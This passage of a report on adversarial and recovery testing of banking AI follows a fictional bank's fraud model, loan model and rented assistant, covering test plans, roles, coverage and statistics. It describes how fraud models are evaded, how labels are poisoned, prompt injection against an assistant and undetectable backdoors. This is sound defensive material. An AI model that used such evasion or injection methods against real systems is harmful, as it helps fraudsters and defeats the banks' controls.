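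| Quarter | Full adversarial test | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Loan model | Live switch of 5% of card payments to fixed rules |
| April–June | Fraud model, May version | Simulation: fraud that the model misses |
| July–September | Assistant with all its tools | Simulation: stop the agent, then manage six weeks without the provider |
| October–December | Fraud model, November version | Simulation: wrong incomes in the loan model; discussion: loss of the cash forecast |

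The live switch takes place in February because card volumes are low and a mistake would hurt fewer customers. To check whether the fallback could also handle December's higher volumes, the planners run last December's payments through a copy of the rules. The exercise on recovering from poisoned labels takes the longest to prepare, and Aldermoor runs it every second year in place of the exercise on missed fraud. For the memo summariser, Aldermoor runs an ordinary security scan and holds a short discussion of how staff would work without it.

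### What should trigger an extra test

Testing only at fixed intervals would leave some new versions untested for months. The FMA also expects tests after larger changes, upgrades and incidents. Changes deserve close attention because 38% of the major incidents that banks report relate to changes in their technology, according to Eurofi. That figure covers all banking technology, and the share for AI may differ.

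Aldermoor ties the size of the extra test to the kind of change:

- After retraining a model or moving its threshold, testers replay the saved attacks. If noticeably more of them succeed than before, they run a full test.
- When the assistant gets a new tool or source of documents, they attack that connection before customers can use it.
- When investigators find a new kind of fraud, they add it to the saved attacks within a week.
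- After a real incident, they repeat the attack or fault on the repaired system.
- When a fallback changes, or loses staff, planners measure its capacity again.

The last trigger is easy to miss because the AI itself hasn't changed. If ten investigators leave, the bank can't manage without its fraud model for as long.

### How one test sets up the next

In May, testers take 800 fraudulent payments that the fraud model held on a recent day and alter them as a fraudster could. The model then releases 60 of the altered payments. If every fraudster copied the method, Aldermoor would miss 60 more frauds a day.

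Continuity planners use this result to open the June exercise. Cardholders normally report about 200 missed frauds a day. The organiser adds 60 a day to a copy of those reports without telling the staff who monitor them. The alarm is set at 300, so it never goes off, and an analyst notices the pattern only on the ninth day. At €190 for each missed fraud, a real attack would have cost €102,600 by then.

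Because the attack was detected late, the bank needs a new alarm threshold. If daily reports vary only by chance around their average of 200, their standard deviation is about 14, the square root of 200. An alarm for any count above 242, three standard deviations above the average, would give a false warning less than once a year. During an attack that raised the average to 260, it would go off on roughly 86% of days. Real counts also rise after weekends and paydays, so staff should first test the threshold on last year's figures. Planners then repeat the exercise to see whether anyone acts on the alarm.

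Adversarial testers should also take new targets from the recovery exercises, attacking the fallback as well as the model it replaces. Aldermoor's fallback is a set of fixed rules that hold every foreign payment above €500, and a fraudster who learns this will charge €499. An attacker might also trigger the switch to these rules by making the model hold thousands of honest payments.

The *Advanced Red Teaming (ART) Framework for the financial sector* (2026) from the Dutch central bank, DNB, includes an optional stage called gold teaming, which turns a simulated attack into a crisis exercise. After the attack ends, an organiser presents its consequences to the tested bank's crisis managers in a walk-through, a tabletop discussion or a simulation. The stage takes four to ten weeks and produces a list of improvements or an evaluation. It tests how managers handle the crisis, so a bank would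 have to add its own exercise in restoring the model.

### Who does what

Each team has a part of the work that it should leave to others, mainly so that nobody marks their own work.

| Who | Job | What to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner, such as the head of cards | Set the pass mark, fund repairs, accept or refuse the remaining risk | Running the test |
| Model validation | Attack the fraud and loan models; measure the side effects of repairs | Building the repair |
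| Security testers | Attack the assistant, its tools and the systems around all three models | Deciding which risks the business can bear |
| Continuity planners | Write and run exercises; measure delays and queues | Repairing the model |
| Internal audit | Check that tests took place, records are accurate and repairs work | Designing or running tests |
| Board | Approve the programme and its budget; decide on the largest risks | Day-to-day testing |

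BaFin describes a similar division. The board has final responsibility for technology risk. Control functions and internal audit commonly take part when a bank introduces AI, depending on how critical the system is. They must stay independent, so if an auditor helps design the attack on the fraud model, someone else has to audit that test.

The business owner's job is the most likely to go wrong, because a head of cards whose bonus depends on keeping blocked payments low has a reason to choose a lenient pass mark. Aldermoor could have the risk department approve the mark before the test, and send any risk above €5 million a year to the board.

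### Between model validation and security

Adversarial testing can be missed if neither the model validators nor the security testers treat it as their job. Validators traditionally compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, using unaltered records, while security testers look for ways into computers. The validators may approve Aldermoor's fraud model and the security team may find nothing wrong with its server, without either team having tested the model with a disguised payment.

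The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests under CBEST, the UK's scheme for controlled attacks on live financial systems. The weaknesses these tests found included poor passwords, unpatched machines, badly tuned monitoring, networks without internal barriers and staff who fell for phishing. None of the technical findings concerned a model that misjudged an altered record.

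The main argument for giving the work to validators is that they understand the data. They know which fields a borrower can change and which must stay consistent with one another. They can also tell whether a repair makes the model worse for honest customers. A security team without this knowledge could spend weeks generating test applications that no real borrower could submit.

On the other side, security testers study what attackers want, what they can steal and how they adapt. Validation is often slow, with approval before launch and periodic review afterwards, while criminals may change methods in a week. An assistant's most serious weakness may be a tool with too many permissions, which is an ordinary security problem. BaFin's guidance also fits the security side better, because it treats AI as technology and does not cover the validation of a model's mathematics.

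Aldermoor should divide the work by system. Validators are better placed to lead on the fraud and loan models, where feasibility is the hard part, and security testers should lead on the assistant. Each test also needs a member of the other team and one named person responsible for it, because otherwise both teams can finish their own work and still leave the test incomplete.

### A test copy or the live system

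Most adversarial tests should be run on a copy, but a copy of the fraud model contains everything an attacker needs for a white-box attack. In some of the British tests, weak separation between development and live systems meant a simulated attack could have done more damage, so Aldermoor has to guard the copy as carefully as the original.

Testing on a copy cannot show whether staff would notice an attack while busy with other work. Aldermoor can check this with a small live test, using its own cards and a cooperating shop. Testers make 50 disguised purchases over a week, and only a few managers know. Afterwards, staff remove those payments from the training data. Fifty purchases are too few to estimate a low success rate, but enough to show whether an alarm reaches the right person.

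### What a threat-led penetration test could add

A threat-led penetration test can show whether an attacker could obtain the model, which a white-box test assumes has already happened. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), testers should have at least 12 weeks for the attack, after about four weeks of gathering intelligence. A small control team manages the test in secret, without the bank's defenders knowing, and can help testers who get stuck if the authority agrees, for example by giving them a login.

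Suppose Aldermoor's test covers card payments. The testers could aim to place one harmless, marked record in the store of fraud labels. If they succeed, the bank learns that poisoning is a realistic threat and which route to close. They should stop there, because corrupting real labels could damage the next version of the model. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) lists uncontrolled changes to data among the actions that contracts with testers should forbid. Validators can then measure the harm on a copy by corrupting as many labels as an attacker with that access could.

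If the control team gave the testers a login to the label store, the report must say so. The test would then show what an insider could do, but not that an outsider could get in.

The secrecy complicates the yearly plan. If planners unknowingly schedule the live switch to fixed rules during those 12 weeks, defenders may mistake the attack for part of the exercise, or the two together may disrupt real payments. Someone on the control team therefore needs the power to move other tests without saying why. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the secret tests have no pass or fail result because their purpose is to reveal strengths and weaknesses, so they cannot replace a test of whether the fraud model meets its pass mark.

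Official frameworks give little guidance on testing AI as a target. The ECB's guide sets out the roles, phases and risks but has no separate procedure for AI. The Bank of England's review covers AI as part of firms' growing exposure and as a tool for attackers. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) also focuses on intruders who use AI, and suggests that banks' own attack teams could use it too. A bank that wants its fraud model attacked in a test will probably have to propose this itself when it sets the scope.

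The tests are becoming more common. Eurofi reports that by March 2026 authorities had notified about 80 banking groups that they must undergo one, though notification may come long before a completed test. Denmark's financial firms have taken part voluntarily since 2019. Britain's STAR-FS scheme has offered similar tests to a wider range of firms since 2024. DNB's framework is open to technology suppliers and to banks that are not ready for a full test or want tests more often.

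### Models that belong to someone else

Aldermoor needs its provider's permission before it attacks the rented assistant. Otherwise, the provider might mistake thousands of hostile prompts for a real attack and suspend the bank's account. The contract should state what the bank may test, how much traffic it may send and whom it should warn.

For services that support critical or important functions, the bank must have a right to audit the provider. BaFin says this right should extend to subcontractors, so that the bank can examine AI logs, training environments and security measures when necessary. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects supervisors to use it as a benchmark in practice (*BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*). A mid-sized bank may still have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

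The ECB allows pooled threat-led tests of a shared provider only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the provider is willing. Aldermoor cannot rely on a pooled test to test the company that runs its model.

Aldermoor can often accept evidence instead of running a test itself. The FMA allows third-party certificates if the tester was independent and suitably qualified. A provider's own results are weaker evidence because the provider chose the test, but they may be the only evidence available for attacks that need the model's weights. Whichever evidence it accepts, Aldermoor must still test its own tools and documents. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) reminds banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology.

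Evidence also goes out of date. If a certificate covers the version of 1 March and the provider replaces that version on 14 May, the bank no longer knows how well the assistant resists attack. The contract should require notice of changes and let the bank keep the old version while it tests the new one.

Aldermoor needs its own alarm to detect unannounced changes. It can work like the canary records for the loan model. Each night the bank sends the assistant the same 300 test requests, some of them hostile, and software checks the actions the assistant takes. The wording of the replies varies from night to night, so the bank counts failures instead of comparing texts. Normally about 2%, or six requests, fail. If Aldermoor sets the alarm to go off at 14 failures, chance alone should trigger it about once a year. A change that raised the failure rate to 7% would trigger it on the first night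 about 95% of the time. After an alarm, staff would switch off the assistant's power to make payments, rerun the full set of injection tests and ask the provider what had changed.

### The record each test should leave

The FMA expects firms to keep the test plan and its scope, detailed results with their severity, the repairs, and proof that the repairs worked. For an AI model, the record also has to state the exact version and what the tester assumed the attacker could do. This is Aldermoor's record of the May test:

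| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Fraud model, version of 4 May; threshold 0.05; test copy |
| Testers | Two model validators and one security tester |
| Attacker's assumed powers | Has stolen card numbers; can choose the amount, time and shop; sees only "approved" or "declined"; gets three attempts per card |
| Payments attacked | 800 frauds that the model had held on one day in April |
| Pass mark | At most 5% released; head of cards set it on 20 April, with the risk department's approval |
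| Result | 60 released (7.5%): fail |
| Main weakness | Payments timed to match the cardholder's habits |
| Planned but not run | Attacks that switch to a different stolen card |
| Repair | Retrain with altered payments labelled as fraud; the head of data science is responsible; due 1 June |
| Side effect | Model holds 9,300 genuine payments a day instead of 9,200 |
| Retest, 3 June | Saved attacks: 6 of 60 still work. New search: 32 of 800 released (4%): pass |
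| Remaining risk | Head of cards accepts it until the November test |
| Next test | Replay after the August retraining |

It matters when the pass mark was set, because a manager who had already seen the result might have set it at 8%. The retest includes a new search for attacks because replaying only the 60 saved ones would have produced six successes and missed most of the remaining problem.

The head of cards can use the side effect to judge whether the repair is worthwhile. Holding 100 more genuine payments costs €1,000 a day. If every fraudster used the method, the repair would stop 28 more frauds a day and save €5,320. It therefore pays for itself if at least a fifth of fraudsters would otherwise use the method.

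The line for work that was planned but not run is based on DNB's *ART Test Summary*, a template with separate headings for the attack scenarios a bank selected and those it carried out. Without that line, a board member who reads "pass" could assume that the model also resists a fraudster who changes cards, even if that attack was never tested.

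## How much of the risk do the tests cover?

A bank can measure test coverage in at least four ways: by the systems tested, the kinds of attack tried, the share of possible inputs examined or the failure scenarios rehearsed. A year of tests like Aldermoor's covers all of the bank's AI by one of these measures and almost none of it by another. A bank that gives its board a single percentage has to say which measure it used.

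### Four meanings of coverage

Aldermoor ranked five AI systems when it planned the year's tests. Staff rehearse or discuss the loss of all five, but they attack only the fraud model, the loan model and the assistant. Recovery tests therefore cover 100% of the systems, and adversarial tests cover 60%.

To count the kinds of attack its tests cover, the bank can use a list published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), names 13 kinds of attack on predictive models such as those that score loans. Aldermoor's adversarial tests include two of them, evasion and black-box evasion. They omit others, including model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, and membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the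 training data.

NIST groups attacks on generative AI by the harm they do. Prompt injection appears in four of the five groups, because it can make an assistant unusable, corrupt what it does, expose private data or get around its limits on misuse. If Aldermoor's testers check only whether money reaches a thief's account, they cover one of those four harms.

Tests always examine a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose the loan model takes ten fields as input and the testers divide each into ten ranges. There are then ten billion combinations of ranges, and a million tests would cover at most 0.01% of them.

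Failure scenarios are the hardest to count, because nobody has a complete list. Aldermoor could pair each of its five systems with six kinds of failure: an outage, a bad data feed, poisoned data, a change in customers, a successful attack and the loss of an outside provider. The year's exercises and discussions cover seven of the 30 combinations. Most of the others can happen, but a few cannot, because the bank built some of the models itself and has no outside provider to lose for them.

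### Which threats the tests can find

In the table below, "detects" means a well-run test should reveal whether the bank has a serious weakness of this kind, though it may not find every instance. "Partly" means the test reveals only some forms of the threat, or only its consequences.

| Threat | Attack with altered records | Prompt-injection test | Threat-led penetration test | Stress test with shifted data | Recovery exercise |
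|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Detects | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Poisoning | Misses | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Prompt injection | Misses | Detects | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Model theft | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | Misses |
| Data drift | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Partly |
| Provider loss | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Shared-model failure | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

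Four of the seven threats have no test that detects them. Poisoning is one, although Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning meant to ruin a model for everyone usually shows up in ordinary performance measures. They also describe research on backdoors that are mathematically impossible to detect. If such backdoors prove practical, no test of the finished model will find them, and a bank will have to rely on controlling who can change its data and code.

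Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a bank. Lunghi and colleagues argue that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to influence a fraud model, because payment systems process so many. The attackers in the Italian bank-transfer study avoided this difficulty by targeting thirty victims at a time, so they didn't need to shift the whole model. That result came from a simulation, but it means that a high volume of payments protects a bank less than it seems to.

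A penetration test can check whether an intruder could steal the model file. To find out whether an outsider could copy the model without breaking in, testers could query it, train a copy on its answers and measure how often the two models agree.

NIST's list doesn't include data drift, the gradual change in the customers or payments a model processes, because Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that occur without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. A bank could try every attack they name and still not know that its loan model makes poor predictions for self-employed borrowers. A stress test with shifted data would reveal this only if somebody thought to increase the share of those borrowers. The bank depends on comparing predictions with outcomes every month to detect shifts that nobody anticipated.

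### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose Aldermoor's testers make 300 attacks on the assistant and none succeeds. If each attack independently has the same probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For n attacks with no successes, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

A 1% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, testers would need about 5,840 trials without a single success.

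The same caution applies to tests in which some attacks succeed. Aldermoor's fraud model passed its June retest because it released 32 of 800 altered payments, or 4%, against a pass mark of 5%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 5.3%, so the true rate could be slightly above the pass mark and the model could have passed by chance.

These calculations assume that the tester and the attacker sample attacks in the same way, but real attackers choose theirs deliberately. If a stolen-card payment can be disguised in 10,000 ways and 40 of them get past the model, a tester who picks 300 at random has about a 30% chance of finding none of the 40. A fraudster who finds one can use it for every payment until the bank notices, which gives a success rate close to 100%, compared with 0.4% for the random tester.

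Attackers also learn from their failures. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that fools a model. Lunghi and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which a fraudster uses up some stolen cards to learn which payments the bank accepts. Because each try improves the next, 63% may be too low. It may also be too high, since repeating a method that the defence reliably blocks gains the attacker nothing. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 rose much more slowly over 200 attempts than they would have if the attempts were independent.

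A failed attack therefore shows only that the model resisted that attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that broke 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to them, and that urged researchers not to rely on well-known attacks alone. In FraudBench, a loan model that looked safe under one attack proved vulnerable to another. Testing language models also has a theoretical limit. If a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour, so no number of failed prompts can show that the assistant is safe from every prompt.

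### A certificate and a fraudster's budget

A certificate goes further because it also rules out attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within its bound. But that bound is usually a distance in the model's units, while a fraudster measures changes in money and effort. Suppose 2% of card payments go to pharmacies. The column that records whether a payment went to a pharmacy has a standard deviation of 0.14, so changing it from 0 to 1 moves the payment about seven standard deviations. A certificate for small changes doesn't cover that move, but buying from a pharmacy instead of an electronics shop may take the fraudster no extra money or effort. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own tests and call their budget a stress test, not a model of what an attack would cost.

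Such a bound covers only tiny changes to a photograph's pixels, so it would miss some real fraud. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

A bank could instead define the bound by cost to the attacker and check each cheap switch of shop, hour or device separately. These checks are realistic for a small tree model. For large neural networks, Vassilev and colleagues report that formal verification still takes a lot of computation and handles only some of the operations the networks use. Randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most common answer across many noisy copies of an input, scales better but typically certifies only some of the records in a test set.

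### Neuron coverage

Because testers can examine so few inputs, researchers have looked for a way to measure whether a model has been tested enough. In ordinary software, programmers measure the share of code that their tests run, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. Neuron coverage, the equivalent for neural networks, is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen threshold. If the loan model has 200 units and the tests activate 190 of them, its neuron coverage is 95%.

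High coverage, meaning that tests activate most of a model's units, is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every unit, and reports errors that appeared only when testing continued after coverage had reached 100%. Activating a unit once reveals little about how it will behave under thousands of other combinations of activity in the network.

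Neuron coverage is also a poor indicator of how many faults a test set will expose. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped similar mistakes by image classifiers and counted each group as one fault. It then drew 60 random test sets of each size and checked whether sets with higher coverage exposed more faults. For four of the networks, at five sizes each, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults was statistically significant in only two of 20 cases, and chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how different the test images were from one another did better, with modest correlations between 0.25 and 0.39 on the same four networks.

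Retraining a model on data with higher neuron coverage doesn't reliably improve it either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that models' quality did not rise steadily as the coverage of their retraining data increased.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a more refined measure based on how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. It reports that this measure does track a test set's ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the measure and the evidence. In its example, a unit's outputs on two tests are +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the extra tests reduce the coverage score.

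The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the same example, it is 62.5 if the smaller values are run first and 100 if the larger ones are. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

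Kim and colleagues object more broadly that coverage and finding faults are different goals. A test set of only strange loan applications might expose many errors while leaving ordinary applicants untested. A bank needs both kinds of test, and one score cannot show that it has them.

Neuron coverage would apply to only one of Aldermoor's three main systems, because the fraud model is made of trees, which have no neurons, and the provider keeps the internals of the assistant's model secret. *ADEPT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for such measures, notes that practitioners find them hard to choose and apply. It also covers mutation testing, which a bank could use on more of its systems. Staff deliberately damage copies of a model, for example by halving the influence of income, and check whether the tests can distinguish each copy from the original. If the tests detect 14 of 20 damaged copies,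 they have found 70% of the planted faults, though real faults may be harder to find.

### Combinations of inputs

Testers can measure combinatorial coverage without access to the inside of a model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of a given number of values that appear in a data set. Before measuring it, testers have to divide continuous fields, such as amounts, into ranges.

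Suppose a payment has five fields with four possible values each. That gives 1,024 possible payments but only 160 pairs of values, such as "night" with "foreign shop". Each payment contains ten pairs, so 16 carefully chosen payments can include every pair once. They contain 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. A tester could report 100% coverage of pairs and still have a 75% chance of missing a fault that occurs only when three particular values appear together.

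Most of the evidence for the method comes from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. There is also some evidence from machine learning. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites work in which data with greater coverage led to a better model, and Kim and colleagues note that a related measure, applied to combinations of features in images, correlates strongly with fault detection. It is hard to know whether the software result applies to fraud models, because a fraud model may combine dozens of fields in a single score.

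The most direct recent test, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), is less encouraging. It gave four small models degraded pictures, for example blurred ones, with questions that contained typing errors. It tested each question 40 times with only the picture or only the wording changed, and 400 times with both changed. The combined changes resemble a customer sending Aldermoor's assistant a blurred invoice with a mistyped question.

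The two Qwen models passed all 40 single tests on some questions, but on 26% to 29% of those questions they failed at least one of the 400 combinations. They still failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests because they failed only a few combinations on each vulnerable question, though someone looking for a weakness needs only one.

Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 of the 400 combinations. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable questions that each method found.

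| How testers chose the 25 tests | First Qwen model | Second Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43 | 44 |
| To include every pair of settings | 53 | 57 |
| Most severe changes first | 65 | 68 |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

Covering every pair worked better than choosing tests at random, but worse than trying the worst cases first. Other models' failures were the best guide to choosing tests, which supports Aldermoor's practice of replaying saved attacks on each new version. However, this evidence comes from accidental errors on pictures, and nobody was adapting the changes to beat the model. Severe tests alone also missed failures. After the Qwen models passed all 25 tests at maximum severity, between 11% and 14% of the accepted questions still failed in some milder combination.

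### What recovery exercises leave out

An announced exercise tests the bank when it is better prepared than usual. Suppose only two of Aldermoor's 12 engineers know how to switch the fraud model off, and the engineers take turns on night duty. If managers know the date, they will make sure one of the two is working. On an ordinary night, the chance that one of them is on duty is one in six. An unannounced exercise would be more realistic, but a bank can't responsibly surprise everyone when live payments are at stake. It could instead announce the week and keep the hour and the fault secret.

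Planners also tend to choose failures they already understand, such as outages, which are easier to stage than silent degradation. Some dependencies never become scenarios. Shelby argues that staff who assess AI models and those responsible for resilience rarely share a register, so a model can pass its fairness and accuracy reviews without anyone recording which service would stop if the model failed.

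If staff repeat an exercise and find a broken data feed in 40 minutes, down from three hours the year before, they may have become better at diagnosis or may just remember the answer. Aldermoor can tell which by breaking a different field each time and using staff who missed the last exercise.

Recovery exercises are also too rare to give much statistical assurance. If a fallback works in three out of three yearly exercises, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 63%. They are valuable because a single exercise is enough to uncover problems such as an archived model that won't load or a queue that staff cannot clear.

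### When many banks fail together

A bank that tests alone cannot see what happens when its competitors fail at the same time. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance a year of losing their assistant. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least five lose it in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten rent the same model, the chance that all ten lose it is 2%. Each bank's risk is the same in both cases, so a bank could not tell from its own tests which case it was in.

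The fallbacks can fail together too. Suppose each of the ten banks needs to move 10,000 requests a day to the same substitute provider, which has room for 30,000. Each bank passes its own exercise because the provider has room for its 10,000 requests. In a real failure, all ten banks would send a total of 100,000 requests a day, and 70% would go unanswered. The same problem arises if the banks have all hired one call-centre company for emergencies.

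A shared model can also keep running while making the same mistake at every bank that uses it. If several banks buy the same fraud model, a criminal who finds a way to fool it can use that method at all of them. Using separately built models gives only partial protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that different models often learn overlapping boundaries between one answer and another, which helps an attack on one model work against others. In lending, an applicant wrongly refused by a shared model at one bank will also be refused at the others that use it. No bank will learn of the mistake from its own records, because a loan that was never made has no repayment history.

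Shelby points out that individual firms cannot see this shared dependence from their own position or remove it with their own controls. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could threaten the whole financial system. Only an authority, or a group of banks willing to share their plans, can add up the demands that banks would place on a substitute provider. The Bank of England's current test of a cloud-provider failure may show how well that works.

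### Is the testing worth its cost?

The strongest practical reason to test is that real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fake websites that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. A bank that tests for such methods can therefore block attacks that people use, even if an expert could still get through. Vassilev and colleagues argue that, despite the theoretical limits, testing can close off many routes and make attacks take more effort than some attackers will put in.

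Testing can also save more than it costs. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to figures cited by Zeng and colleagues. If three people spend 20 working days on Aldermoor's May test at €600 a day each, the test costs €36,000. If half of all fraudsters would otherwise use the weakness it found, the repair saves a net €1,660 a day and covers the cost of the test in 22 days, excluding the cost of retraining.

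This saving assumes the fraudsters keep using the same disguise. If they quickly find another, Aldermoor still bears the cost of the repair but loses most of the benefit. Defences also tend to reduce accuracy, according to Lunghi and colleagues, and this may not be justified when the threat is absent. These objections count against particular repairs more than against testing, because Aldermoor has to run the test to learn how large the weakness is and what a repair would cost. It can then decide to leave the model alone.

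The more serious objection is that a pass can make a bank less careful. The 13 broken defences are the best evidence for this, because they looked effective in published results until somebody attacked them properly. Vassilev and colleagues say this happens often, partly because researchers need a lot of time and skill to try to break their own work. Banks have a similar incentive to stop early, since a team that runs a gentle test gets a good result sooner.

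Better tests exposed those 13 failures, which is an argument for testing. Banks can also be overconfident without testing, since some of the British executives in KPMG's survey were confident without having run a test. None of this evidence compares managers' confidence before and after a test, so it does not show how often a pass misleads them.

The harm from false confidence depends on what the bank changes after its model passes the tests. Suppose Aldermoor reports that its loan model resisted 300 attacks. An undetected weakness costs the bank no more than before if it leaves its other controls in place. But if the bank uses the result to justify raising the limit for automatic approval from €5,000 to €15,000, a dishonest applicant who finds the weakness can take three times as much.
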